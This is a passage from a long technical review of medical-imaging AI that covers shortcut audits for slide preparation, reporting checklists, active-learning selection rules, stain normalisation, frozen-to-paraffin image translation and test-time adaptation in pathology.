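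A high score also doesn't prove that the model performs worse as a result. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, features from HistoEncoder grouped tiles by slide more visibly than those of the other foundation models, but HistoEncoder had the highest median accuracy on slides left out of training. The benchmark has only nine slides, so its ranking of models is uncertain, but it does show that features can strongly reflect the slide they came from and still be useful.

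The opposite test, predicting the diagnosis from the suspected shortcut alone, is often more informative. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) describes models that identify a brain disease from the tissue around it. The researchers had sampled that tissue in two ways that gave slides of different sizes, so they checked how well size alone predicted the broad category of disease. Size accounted for much of the models' apparent ability to predict those categories, but not for their results on other tasks. The same check for sample preparation needs only a spreadsheet, and it would reveal the link between freezing and normal tissue in The Cancer Genome Atlas before anyone trained a model.

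### What reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is one of two general guidelines that cover parts of an audit. It sets out 27 items for studies of medical prediction models. Under its items, researchers should describe how representative their data are, report patients' characteristics for each data source, compare the training data with the test data, and give accuracy with confidence intervals for key subgroups. The guideline's examples of subgroups are sociodemographic, and it doesn't mention slide preparation.

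*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents an updated 44-item checklist for imaging studies. A new item covers how the images were acquired, but its examples, such as MRI sequence and X-ray tube current, are all from radiology. Researchers are also asked to justify the size of the test set and to identify the groups in which the model works best and worst.

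| Part of the audit | PRECY-AI | CLAIM | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each preparation | Required | Not named | Not named |
| Preparation by diagnosis | No | No | No |
| Accuracy for each preparation | No | If it is among the best or worst groups | If researchers consider it a key subgroup |
| Confidence intervals | No | Yes | Yes |

A study could therefore satisfy all three and still leave out the table that would expose a shortcut. Researchers also follow guidelines selectively. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental X-ray studies, the average study met 73.3% of the CLAIM items, but none reported patients' characteristics separately for the training and test sets.

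### From finding a gap to closing it

An audit may miss a disparity that exists. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on artificial data with known flaws, gives three explanations for a clean result, all of which produce the same printed output: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

Auditors can also find gaps that aren't real. If they compare 20 groups in independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends reporting the adjustment for multiple comparisons and the statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. It treats an audit as a way to decide where to investigate next, because it can find a disparity without identifying the cause.

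In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 65.6% of the images in one dataset came from men, and a model's AUC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. Adding more images of women may not close this gap, because when Alloula and colleagues balanced the sexes in the training data for two other chest X-ray models, accuracy barely changed.

No published audit of preparation type seems to have led to a measured improvement. The Brown group came close when, after its SurePath models did badly on ThinPrep, it assembled the collection in *BMT*, which has 600 ThinPrep images from 180 slides, with three pathologists agreeing on every diagnosis. But the group didn't compare the old and new models on the same ThinPrep images, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

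*STARC-9* (2025) reports that models trained on two public collections of tissue tiles were less than 90% accurate on independent slides from Stanford. One collection had compression artefacts and the other contained wrongly classified tiles, so the team built a new dataset of colorectal tissue. However, one of the old collections was of stomach cancer, so the change of organ may explain some of the errors.

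Finding a plausible cause doesn't guarantee a fix either. *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology* describes networks that could predict whether a cancer would spread, but only on slides that the laboratory had processed at the same time as the training slides. Pathologists could see that the two batches differed in colour. Two methods of correcting the colours didn't help, so either the correction was incomplete or colour wasn't the main cause.

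The best examples of a successful repair involve problems other than preparation type. Rolf removed the all-benign skin images, and the Japanese depth-imaging system used a separate class for navicular cells. In both cases, the researchers had identified a specific fault and could correct it without changing much else.

A comparable test for frozen sections would be to set aside the audit's test slides and retrain the model twice, once with extra frozen slides and once with the same number of extra paraffin slides. If only the model trained with extra frozen slides became more accurate on the frozen test slides, the shortage of frozen slides in the training data would be the likely cause of the original model's errors on them. The test set would need far more than 20 frozen cancers to show this difference.

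## Trials of active learning: choosing which slides to label next

When a laboratory finds that its model does badly on one preparation, the obvious response is to label more slides of that kind. Pathologists have little time for labelling, so it matters which slides they get. Active learning leaves the choice to an algorithm, which works in rounds:

1. Train the model on the slides that already have labels.
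2. Run it on the unlabelled slides (the pool) and score each one by how much its label is likely to help.
3. Have an expert label the highest-scoring slides.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

Researchers usually test active learning on a collection of slides that already has labels. They hide the labels, reveal them only for the slides the algorithm picks, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of randomly picked slides.

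### How the rules score a slide

The most common rule picks the slides that the model is least sure about. If the model gives diagnosis *c* a probability *p*_c, its uncertainty about slide *x* is the entropy

*H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c

With two diagnoses and natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when the model is split 50:50, 0.33 at 90:10 and 0 when it is certain. Some methods instead use the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses. With only two diagnoses, the margin ranks slides in the same order as entropy, but with more, the choice between them can noticeably affect accuracy. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) compared selection rules on everyday photographs in 100 classes. After eight rounds of 100 labels, accuracy was 88.3% with the margin rule, 86.4% with random choice and 84.0% with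 entropy.

Entropy is equally high for a slide that nobody could diagnose and for one that the model just hasn't learned to diagnose yet. A rule called BALD tries to separate the two. It runs the network several times, switching off different random parts of it each time, and computes

BALD(*x*) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If every run gives a blurred slide a 50% probability of cancer, both terms are 0.69 and the score is zero. If half the runs give a probability of 100% and the other half give 0%, the average is still 50%, but each run has an entropy of zero. The score is then 0.69, and a label would show which runs are right.

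Core-set selection ignores the predicted diagnosis and looks for variety. Writing *f*(*x*) for the network's features, it picks the pool slide *u* whose nearest labelled slide *l* is furthest away:

next slide = argmax over *u* of [ min over *l* of ‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*l*)‖ ]

If the features separate SurePath from ThinPrep, this rule will quickly select examples from an unlabelled SurePath group. It will select pen marks and folded tissue just as quickly, because they are also unlike everything else.

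Some hybrid rules are designed for distribution shift. Su, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Active Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, introduced one called AADA. A second network estimates *D*(*x*), the probability that an image comes from the original data and not the new data, and the score is

*s*(*x*) = [(1 − *D*(*x*)) / *D*(*x*)] × *H*(*x*)

An image with *D* at 0.5 has a score equal to its entropy, while one with *D* at 0.1 has a score nine times its entropy. AADA also trains the main network to make the two kinds of data hard to tell apart. Su and colleagues found this necessary because the second network can otherwise separate them so easily that nearly all the new images get the same high score.

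Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*, object that AADA may pick outliers, or many images that are nearly the same. Their rule, CLUE, divides the new images into as many clusters as there are labels to spend. It looks for the clusters *X*_k and centres *μ*_k that minimise

Σ_k (1/*Z*_k) Σ_{x in X_k} *H*(*x*) ‖*f*(*x*) − *μ*_k‖²

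where *Z*_k is the total entropy in cluster *k*. Uncertain images pull the centres towards themselves, so more of the clusters end up in regions where the model is unsure. The expert then labels the image closest to each centre. Across six shifts between kinds of everyday image, such as from clip art to sketches, CLUE beat earlier methods by up to 9%. Neither AADA nor CLUE was designed around microscope slides, and neither paper tests them on any.

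### Two hundred labels

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 unlabelled slides, 1,800 ThinPrep and 200 SurePath, and can label only 200 of them. Choosing at random would give about 20 SurePath slides, usually between 12 and 28, while choosing equal numbers of each type would give 100.

The yield from an uncertainty rule depends on how the model scores SurePath slides. In the earlier single cut-off example, each slide has one measurement and half the slides are malignant. Benign ThinPrep slides average 0 and malignant ones average 2, and a model trained only on ThinPrep has its cut-off at 1. Entropy is highest near the cut-off, so the rule picks the 200 slides that measure closest to 1.

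| How the laboratory picks 200 slides | SurePath slides picked |
|---|---|
| At random | About 20 |
| Equal quota | 100 |
| Entropy, if SurePath measures 1 unit higher | 19 |
| Entropy, if SurePath measures 3 units higher | 2 or 3 |
| Entropy, if half the SurePath slides are out of focus | 105, of which 5 are readable |

With a shift of one unit, the model makes many more mistakes on SurePath slides than on ThinPrep slides, but the entropy rule still picks no more SurePath slides than random selection would.

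With a shift of three units, the model flags 98% of benign SurePath slides and gives a typical one a 98% chance of being malignant. The entropy of such a slide is only 0.09, so the rule does not select it. The two or three SurePath slides that it does select measure about 1, unusually low for SurePath, and are almost certainly benign. The laboratory would end the round with no labelled malignant SurePath slides. BALD would not help if all its runs were equally confident.

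The last row has the opposite problem. If the out-of-focus slides contain no information the model can use, it scores them all at 50:50 and they go to the top of the list. The laboratory then gets more SurePath slides than under an equal quota, but the expert can't diagnose 100 of them. An equal quota would have included about 50 readable SurePath slides. BALD would help here because it would give the blurred slides a score near zero.

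With the three-unit shift, AADA would do better than plain entropy. If *D* is 0.1 for SurePath, a typical benign SurePath slide scores 0.81, more than the most ambiguous ThinPrep slide with *D* at 0.5. But a typical malignant SurePath slide scores only 0.03, because the model is even more certain of its prediction. Nearly all the SurePath slides in the first batch would therefore be benign, and a network retrained on them could learn to treat SurePath slides as benign. Later rounds might correct this, but setting a quota for each preparation and choosing slides at random within it would avoid the problem.

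Since a laboratory already knows how it prepared each slide, *D* is more useful for differences that nobody recorded.

The first few minority labels can improve accuracy far more than later ones. Suppose the laboratory uses its SurePath labels only to set a separate SurePath cut-off, halfway between the benign and malignant averages. With the three-unit shift, the original model gets 49% of SurePath slides wrong. Twenty labelled slides, half of them malignant, would reduce this to about 16.5% on average, and 100 would reduce it to 16.0%, close to the lowest possible rate of 15.9%. Random choice therefore gets nearly all of the benefit here, and the quota's other 80 SurePath labels might be more useful on ThinPrep slides. A deep network has much more to learn than one cut-off and would need more slides, although accuracy in Gustafsson and Rantalainen's prostate experiment also rose most steeply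 with the first few added.

### Confident mistakes and distracting artefacts

Models do make wrong predictions with high confidence on real cell images from new sources. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 image models on white blood cells in blood smears. They kept each model's settings fixed ("frozen"), trained a simple classifier on its features using one public collection, and tested it on that collection and three others.

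They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. On the original collection this was 0.004, so the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly. On the other collections it averaged 0.35, and the classifiers were mostly overconfident. With two of the models, the classifiers recognised only 16–20% of the lymphocytes from a new source and labelled the rest as neutrophils, a different kind of white blood cell.

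The collections differed in scanner, stain and laboratory, so preparation was only one possible cause. Sharma and Tapadiva also didn't run active learning. But an entropy rule relies on the model's confidence, which was very inaccurate where a laboratory would want new labels. Rescaling the confidence with labelled images from the original collection barely helped, leaving its error at 0.32, while using labels from the new source cut the error to 0.07. A laboratory would therefore be wise to label a random sample of the new preparation before relying on any uncertainty rule.

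In pathology too, Schmidt, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found in *Focused Active Learning for Histopathological Image Classification* that existing selection rules were "distracted" by pen marks, tissue folds and ambiguous images of prostate tissue. Their method, FocAL, favours images whose labels should reduce the model's uncertainty, and gives lower priority to images that look inherently ambiguous and to outliers whose features lie in a sparser region than those of their neighbours. With 4,400 labelled tiles, 0.69% of those available, it reached a kappa of 0.764 for agreement with the pathologists' grades, better than the other rules they tested.

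The outlier penalty could rank images from a new preparation too low, because FocAL judges how unusual an image is by comparing it with the labelled ones. If these are all ThinPrep, the first SurePath images might look like artefacts and drop to the bottom of the list. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need to learn every possible artefact. That is reasonable for pen marks, but the model does need to learn a preparation that the laboratory uses every week. Applying the penalty separately within each preparation would probably fix this, if each has some labelled slides to start with.

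Other methods favour familiar images by design. *Synergizing Deep Learning-Enabled Preprocessing and Human–AI Integration for Efficient Automatic Ground Truth* (Collazo, Vargas and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach in which the model labels images and passes the labels it is most confident about to an expert, who only has to accept or reject each one. In the group's earlier work, this approach had produced acceptable labels for only 55% of the images after five rounds. Collazo and colleagues suspect that the most confident labels belonged to images resembling the training set, so unfamiliar images were never added to it. When they adjusted the brightness of new images to match the training set, experts accepted 92%.

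That result fits their explanation, but they worked only with fluorescence images of frozen sections of mouse hearts. An entropy rule is meant to do the opposite, by selecting images for which the model's predictions are uncertain. With the three-unit shift, though, it too would leave out most of the unfamiliar slides.

### Trials on tissue

Doyle, Monaco and colleagues (2011), in *An active learning based classification strategy for the minority class problem*, combined active learning with a quota for each class. They used about 12,600 small regions from 100 prostate biopsies, and only 4% of the regions were cancerous. A committee of decision trees voted on each region, and regions with split votes were eligible for labelling. The researchers then added equal numbers of cancerous and benign regions to the training set.

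In ten trials, they compared this with active learning without the quota, random choice with the quota, and plain random choice. With 60 training regions, the combined method had nearly the same AUC as a classifier trained on all 11,242 regions in the pool. The other three methods had AUCs about 0.05 lower, so neither the quota nor active learning achieved this result alone.

However, the four methods had training sets of the same size but needed different numbers of expert labels. An expert has to examine a region to determine whether it is cancerous. If 4% of regions are cancerous and the expert sees them at random, finding the 30 cancerous regions for a balanced set of 60 would take about 750 labels. Fewer would be needed if the expert saw regions that split the committee, which probably contain more cancer, but the methods without a quota needed only 60. Doyle and colleagues acknowledge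 the extra labelling and give a formula for predicting it. They also found that raising the share of cancer to 80% improved accuracy slightly but increased the labelling effort about tenfold.

A quota for preparation type requires much less labeling. The laboratory can look up the preparation in its records before anyone labels the slide, so 100 SurePath slides require only 100 labels. The biopsy trial's results are encouraging for quotas in general, but the trial balanced diagnoses rather than preparation types. Regions from the same biopsy could also appear in both the training and test sets, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

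*Histology segmentation using active learning on regions of interest in oral cavity* (Folmsbee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which pathologists chose which images to add to the training set. The model outlined tumour, muscle and other tissues in slides of mouth cancer. Training started with four of the 21 available regions. In each round, pathologists graded the model's outlines from 0 to 5, and the researchers added the four regions with the worst outlines to the training set. After three rounds, the average Dice coefficient (the F1 score calculated over pixels) was 0.461, compared with 0.375 when regions were chosen at random.

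| Average Dice | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outlines chosen by pathologists | 0.420 | 0.391 | 0.461 |
| Random choice, mean of three runs | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.375 |

Both rows drop in the second round, and random choice gained nothing from eight extra regions, so the scores are clearly noisy. The active method also had only one run. Even if it beat all three random runs, a fourth random run would do the same by chance one time in four. The two methods didn't differ significantly in AUC. The trial is weak evidence that choosing the worst outlines works better than random choice.

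The design is still good for a preparation gap because a pathologist who looks at the output, unlike an entropy rule, can see that a model is wrong even when it is confident. Somebody has to review every candidate in every round, though grading an outline is much quicker than drawing one.

Vali, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the trial most relevant to distribution shift, reported in *Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images*. They started with 10 random slides from a pool of 190 colorectal cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, added 20 per round, and tested the models on 70 slides from five hospitals in Austria, Germany and Japan. Their new rule, SHAL, uses entropy at first and gradually switches to BALD, with a bonus for slides that seem to contain rare tissue types. The table gives average Dice scores at the five outside hospitals.

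| Rule | 50 slides labelled | 110 slides labelled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAL | 0.789 | 0.815 |
| Random | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| Core-set | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Entropy | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| BALD | 0.718 | 0.807 |

At 50 slides, random choice matched core-set and beat the two standard uncertainty rules, entropy and BALD. By 110 slides, both rules were ahead, but by less than 0.01.

SHAL's lead over random choice is also small, and may be partly luck. Before any rule had chosen a slide, models trained on just 10 random slides already had Dice scores ranging from 0.558 to 0.616 on the American test slides. That spread is more than twice SHAL's lead at 50 slides, though scores probably vary less as the training set grows. SHAL also ignored tiles that were mostly background according to the experts' outlines, which a laboratory wouldn't have for unlabelled slides. The outside hospitals used different stains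 and scanners, but Vali and colleagues don't compare preparation types.

### Trials on cells

In *Deep convolutional neural networks using an active learning strategy for cervical cancer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) picked ThinPrep images from one Chinese hospital at random, so despite the paper's title, they didn't test a rule for selecting images. They used the model to speed up the labelling. Pathologists outlined the nuclei in 100 images by hand. A model trained on those images outlined the nuclei in 200 more, the pathologists corrected its outlines, and a retrained model did the same for the last 150.

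This took 19 hours, compared with 75 hours to label all 450 images by hand. The final model was also slightly better, with an F1 of 98.7% against 97.0% on 50 test images. The first 100 images took about 17 of the 19 hours. The other 350 took 2.3 hours, or about 24 seconds each, although a typical image had around 50 nuclei. That is enough time to fix a few obvious mistakes but not to inspect every nucleus. A model trained on ThinPrep slides would probably miss more nuclei on SurePath slides. The pathologists would then have to slow down, or the training set would label the missed nuclei as background.

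Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Active Labeling for Data-Efficient Cervical Cell Classification*, tested an uncertainty rule on a public collection of 40,299 cervical cell images in 23 categories. They scored each image's uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of its most likely category. With 1,000 to 6,000 labels, and five runs at each budget, their method was more accurate than their baseline and than a method that also learned from unlabelled images. Their method also gave uncertain images extra weight in training, and accuracy was lower without this weighting, so the gain did not come from the selection rule alone. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the trial did not test the method under distribution shift.

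The experiment closest to the 90:10 pool used no images. In *The impacts of active and self-supervised learning on efficient annotation*, Geuenich, Gong and Campbell (2024) classified single cells by the genes or proteins they expressed. They built pools with 450 cells of one type and 50 of another and allowed 100 labels. Uncertainty rules generally did better than both random choice and a method that grouped similar cells and sampled evenly from the groups, which is roughly an automatic quota.

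This may not carry over to preparation types. In these pools the minority was a class the classifier had to learn, so its uncertainty about where that class began was a good guide to which examples to label. In a diagnostic task the model predicts the diagnosis, not the preparation, so it can be confident in its diagnosis of every SurePath slide and still have the boundary between benign and malignant in the wrong place.

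### Quotas as the comparison to beat

Active learning often looks better than it should because it is compared with plain random choice. *nnActive* (2025) tested several active learning rules on three-dimensional medical scans, where the organs to be outlined may fill only a small part of the image. All of the rules beat plain random choice more often than they lost. The researchers then tried random choice with a quota, so that up to two thirds of the labelled patches contained one of the structures of interest. Only the entropy rule beat the two-thirds quota more often than it lost, and only slightly.

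*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) improved on entropy in the same benchmark by spreading choices across predicted classes and adding random noise to the scores. The noise helps because the top-scoring images are often near copies of each other. The new rule performed best overall, but the two-thirds quota still won about 20% of the comparisons.

Active learning is hardest when few labels are available. Gupte and colleagues cite several studies in which established selection rules then did worse than random choice, because a model trained on a few images gives unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty. To choose a better starting set, they grouped the photographs by their foundation-model features and labelled the one nearest the centre of each group. In the 100-class task, this raised accuracy after the first 100 labels from 48.0% to 72.4%. If foundation-model features separate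 preparations as clearly as they separate hospitals, this method would probably include slides from each preparation from the start. A random starting set of 20 slides from the 90:10 pool would have a 12% chance of containing no SurePath slides.

### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have tested active learning on a gap between preparation types. The trials by Li and by Collazo each used a single preparation, and the others varied the hospital, the tissue or the diagnosis. It is therefore unknown whether any selection rule would close a gap between ThinPrep and SurePath, or between paraffin and frozen sections, faster than a simple quota.

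A first trial wouldn't need new labels, because Jang and colleagues already had labels for frozen and paraffin slides of six cancers. Researchers could train a model on paraffin slides, build a pool that is 90% paraffin and 10% frozen, hide the pool's labels and give each selection method the same labelling budget. The methods should include random choice, an equal quota filled at random, entropy alone, entropy within an equal quota, and a rule designed for domain shift, such as CLUE. Comparing entropy alone with entropy within a quota would show whether entropy fails because it picks too few frozen slides or the wrong ones.

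Each method would need at least ten runs with different starting slides, because scores varied so much in the colorectal and oral cancer trials. A slide that the expert can't read should still count against the labeling budget. If the trial uses an archive where every slide already has a label, the researchers would have to put some unreadable slides back into the pool, or the trial would miss one of the main ways that uncertainty rules fail.

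The test set should contain both preparations and come from hospitals outside the pool. The researchers should report sensitivity and specificity for each preparation at a fixed cut-off, as well as how many frozen slides each rule picked in each round and how many of those were cancers. Detecting a rise in sensitivity on frozen slides from 80% to 90% would take about 200 that contain cancer, or somewhat fewer because every model reads the same slides. If a randomly filled quota did as well as the best algorithm, a laboratory could choose slides from its own records without the algorithm.

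## Trials of methods that change images or features instead of adding labels

A laboratory without time to label more slides can use unlabelled ones to try to improve its model's accuracy on a new preparation. It can recolour images of the new slides, redraw them in the style of the preparation the model was trained on, or adjust the model to fit them. How well this works depends on how the two preparations differ. Software can correct a difference in colour, but it can't recover chromatin texture that ice crystals have destroyed.

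### Matching the colours

Stain normalisation recolours a slide to match a reference slide. Macenko and colleagues published a widely used method in 2009. For an H&E slide, the steps are:

1. Convert the brightness *I* of each pixel in red, green and blue light into optical density, −log₁₀(*I*/*I*₀), where *I*₀ is the brightness of clear glass. Twice as much dye gives twice the density, and the densities of two dyes add up.
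2. Discard the nearly transparent pixels.
3. Plot the others as points in three dimensions, one for each colour of light, and find the plane that fits them best. Every pixel is a mixture of two dyes, so the points lie close to a plane.
4. Measure each point's angle within the plane. Points at one extreme are nearly pure haematoxylin and points at the other are nearly pure eosin, which gives the colour of each dye on this slide.
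5. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains.
6. Scale those amounts to the range on the reference slide, and rebuild the image with the reference slide's dye colours.

The software applies the same rule to every pixel on the slide, and the new colour depends only on the old one. If the darkest nuclei on a frozen slide contain 2.0 units of haematoxylin and those on the reference slide contain 1.5, the software multiplies every haematoxylin amount by 0.75. A swollen nucleus becomes paler but stays the same size. If freezing has blurred the chromatin so that clumps and gaps both measure 1.6, both become 1.2 and the clumps stay invisible. A hole left by ice contains no dye, so it stays blank. Recolouring also can't separate the overlapping layers of cells that Sultana and colleagues describe in conventional smears.

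In Kather's colorectal experiment, the paraffin-trained model did better on paraffin slides than the frozen-trained one even after colour matching.

Colour matching helps when colour is the problem. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports that models scored between 2% and 12% lower on colorectal tiles without Macenko normalisation than on tiles from the same slides with it. This is probably because most public training images are already normalised, so the original colours differed more from those in the training data.

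Foundation models' features contain much more than colour, though. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), Macenko normalisation reduced how strongly the features reflected the slide a tile came from by only 5.5% to 20.5%, depending on the model. It also slightly weakened the features' link to disease. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), normalisation changed the accuracy of classifiers built on UNI and Prov-GigaPath by more than 11 points each on one set of outside slides, raising one and lowering the other.

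Reinhard normalisation is simpler than Macenko's method and matches only the average and spread of each colour channel. According to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), it was worse than Macenko's at stopping models from using the hospital as a shortcut. When hospital and diagnosis were completely linked in training, several models had AUCs near zero. Scores that far below 0.5 suggest that the models ranked slides by hospital and that the test data reversed the link.

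A newer method, *SemaNorm* (2026), trains a network to recolour tiles while preserving cell shapes and the features that foundation models extract. Conventional normalisation shifted those features even in models designed to tolerate stain differences, so it may alter more than colour. SemaNorm reduced the shift, but because it preserves cell shapes, it also preserves any distortion caused by freezing.

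### Redrawing frozen sections as paraffin

Image translation, a more ambitious method, uses a network to redraw each frozen tile as it might have looked in paraffin. The network can't learn from matching pairs, because nobody can both freeze a slice of tissue and embed that slice in paraffin. *A generative adversarial approach to facilitate archival-quality histopathologic diagnoses* (Falahkheirkhah, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used 49 frozen kidney sections and 49 adjacent paraffin sections from 40 patients with kidney cancer. Even adjacent sections contain different cells, so comparing them pixel by pixel would be meaningless.

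They used a CycleGAN, which gets around this by training two translators at once. *G*_P turns frozen tiles into paraffin style and *G*_F does the reverse. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell the translated tiles from real ones, and each translator learns to fool them. Nothing so far stops *G*_P from producing a realistic paraffin tile that has nothing to do with the patient. The cycle-consistency loss is meant to prevent that:

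*L*_cycle = ‖*G*_F(*G*_P(*x*)) − *x*‖₁ + ‖*G*_P(*G*_F(*y*)) − *y*‖₁

Here *x* is a frozen tile, *y* is a paraffin tile, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Translating a tile to the other style and back should return the original.

However, the loss measures only how closely an image matches the original after passing through both generators. If *G*_P made every benign nucleus look malignant and every malignant one look benign, and *G*_F swapped them back, the loss would be zero. With equal numbers of benign and malignant tiles, the discriminators wouldn't detect the swap either. The loss also discourages some useful repairs. If *G*_P fills in a hole left by ice, *G*_F has to put the hole back in exactly the same place.

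Like the method that Gadermayr and colleagues tried on thyroid sections, AI-FFPE, the method in *Deep Learning-based Frozen Section to FFPE Translation*, checks the content patch by patch instead of converting the image back and comparing it with the original. It also adds a penalty, ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖₁, for every pixel that changes. The penalty applies to repairs as well as mistakes, so its weight is a compromise between allowing repairs and preventing mistakes. An attention block, which weighs different parts of the tile against each other, helps the network choose where to make changes.

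The developers trained AI-FFPE on lung and brain slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, then asked 20 pathologists to tell its tiles from real paraffin ones. The pathologists judged about 56% of the generated tiles to be real, but only 49% of the real brain tiles and 44% of the real lung tiles. The generated tiles were convincing, but the test didn't measure whether each one matched the frozen tile it was made from. A program that ignored the frozen tile and returned a real paraffin tile from another patient would also have passed.

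A better test used a classifier trained on paraffin slides. Translating the images of frozen slides raised its AUC from 0.906 to 0.952 for telling lung adenocarcinoma from squamous carcinoma, and from 0.912 to 0.984 for telling low-grade gliomas from glioblastomas. These large gains required no new diagnoses. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Developed to Help Make Real-Time Diagnoses During Surgery* (2022) adds that pathologists also diagnosed the translated images more accurately than the frozen originals, and that the team tested the method on separate data from Turkey. The statement gives no figures and says that prospective clinical studies should follow.

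In the kidney study, five pathologists, three of them also authors, judged 35 frozen images, 35 translated ones and 35 real paraffin ones in random order. They rated how closely each image resembled a paraffin image, from 1 to 5, and graded the cancer. The table gives the average rating and the agreement between pathologists (Fleiss' kappa).

| Images | Resemblance to paraffin | Agreement on benign or cancer | Agreement on grade |
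|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.88 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Translated | 2.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Real paraffin | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Translation closed about 40% of the gap in agreement on cancer and half of the gap on grade. But higher agreement doesn't show that the pathologists were more accurate, because if the network smoothed away the irregular nuclei of high-grade tumours, they could all agree on a grade that was too low. The team had marked the tumour areas on the original slides, so it could have measured how often the pathologists were right.

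### Detail that a network invents or removes

Falahkheirkhah and colleagues report that folds, tears and swollen cells sometimes remained in the translated images. A pathologist can see these flaws, so they are less dangerous than convincing detail that was never in the tissue.

Without the penalty on changed pixels, AI-FFPE added red blood cells to some tiles, which could look like bleeding. With the penalty, false bleeding was still common early in training, though the developers say it had disappeared by the end. Without the attention block, the network filled in too many blank areas, including the insides of blood vessels. The finished version still fills gaps left by ice, even though the frozen tile doesn't show what was there before.

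*AI-augmented intraoperative decision-making workflows in diffuse midline glioma biopsy using cryosection pathology* describes a system that runs AI-FFPE before a foundation model, and states that the translation will not introduce new artefacts. AI-FFPE's developers were more cautious, writing, based on example images, that it does not "seem" to introduce misleading structures. *F2FLDM* (2024) lists new artefacts as a known problem of translation.

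A translator is more likely to invent features when its two sets of training images contain different proportions of tumour. Suppose 90% of the paraffin tiles contain tumour but only 60% of the frozen ones do. If the translator preserved the tissue content, 60% of its output would contain tumour, and a discriminator could detect the surplus of normal tissue. To match the paraffin mix exactly, the translator would have to make three quarters of the normal tiles look like tumour. The Cancer Genome Atlas has this kind of imbalance, since its purely normal tissue is mostly frozen. *Deep learning-enabled realistic virtual histology with ultraviolet photoacoustic remote sensing microscopy*, which translates a different kind of image into H&E style, used roughly equal amounts of benign and malignant tissue to reduce this risk.

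Some newer methods restrict what the network may change. *Enhancing frozen histological section images using permanent-section-guided deep learning with nuclei attention* avoids generating anything in blank regions. *PRISM* (2026) adds a penalty if a diagnostic classifier gives the translated tile a different diagnosis from the frozen original. But the classifier was trained on paraffin sections, so its diagnosis of the frozen tile may be wrong. If it classifies a frozen tumour as benign, the penalty discourages changes that would make the tumour easier to recognise.

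Most recent comparisons don't test diagnosis at all. They use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones:

FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2√(*C*₁*C*₂))

The *μ* are the average features of each set, the *C* are their covariance tables, and Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* (2026), a model called MUPAD scored 324 on lung tissue and AI-FFPE scored 435. But AI-FFPE's developers had reported a score of 28 for lung, so the numbers can't be compared between papers. FID is also calculated over whole sets of images, so shuffling the translated tiles among patients wouldn't change it.

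Other teams run models on frozen slides without redrawing them. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a foundation model pretrained on frozen brain sections. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tests its model on original frozen slides from 11 groups of patients at five centres, using the final paraffin diagnosis as the correct answer. Working from the original slides removes the risk of invented tissue, but pretraining on frozen sections requires many of them. A useful trial would compare this approach with translation on the same slides.

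### Adapting a model at the time of use

Other methods adjust the model instead of the image. Deep CORAL aligned features from single photographs for the Brown team's cervical models, and *HASD* (Schüffler, 2025) aligns the features of whole slides from different centres. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on each new batch of slides just before it makes its predictions.

Jiang, Jin and colleagues ran the largest trial in cytology, reported in *Generalizable Cervical Cancer Screening via Large-scale Pretraining and Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). They collected 127,471 cervical slides from 48 centres and built a system, Smart-CCS. They pretrained an encoder on 100 million unlabelled tiles, drawn from a pool of 112,062 slides at 39 centres. They then used labelled slides to train a detector that finds suspicious cells and a classifier that combines them into a result for the slide.

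For the adaptation step, the system stores as prototypes the features of the training slides that it classified most confidently in each category. When a new batch arrives, the system makes an altered copy of each slide's cells and, without needing labels for the new slides, updates the classifier so that each slide's features move closer to those of its copy and of the nearest prototypes. The classifier has two versions, a student and a slower-changing teacher. The update also brings the two versions' outputs closer together, and the final prediction combines both.

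Jiang and colleagues tested the system at six centres that had supplied no slides for pretraining. The table gives AUCs for detecting any abnormality.

| Centre | Basic system | With pretraining | With pretraining and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC8 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.923 |
| RC9 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.963 |
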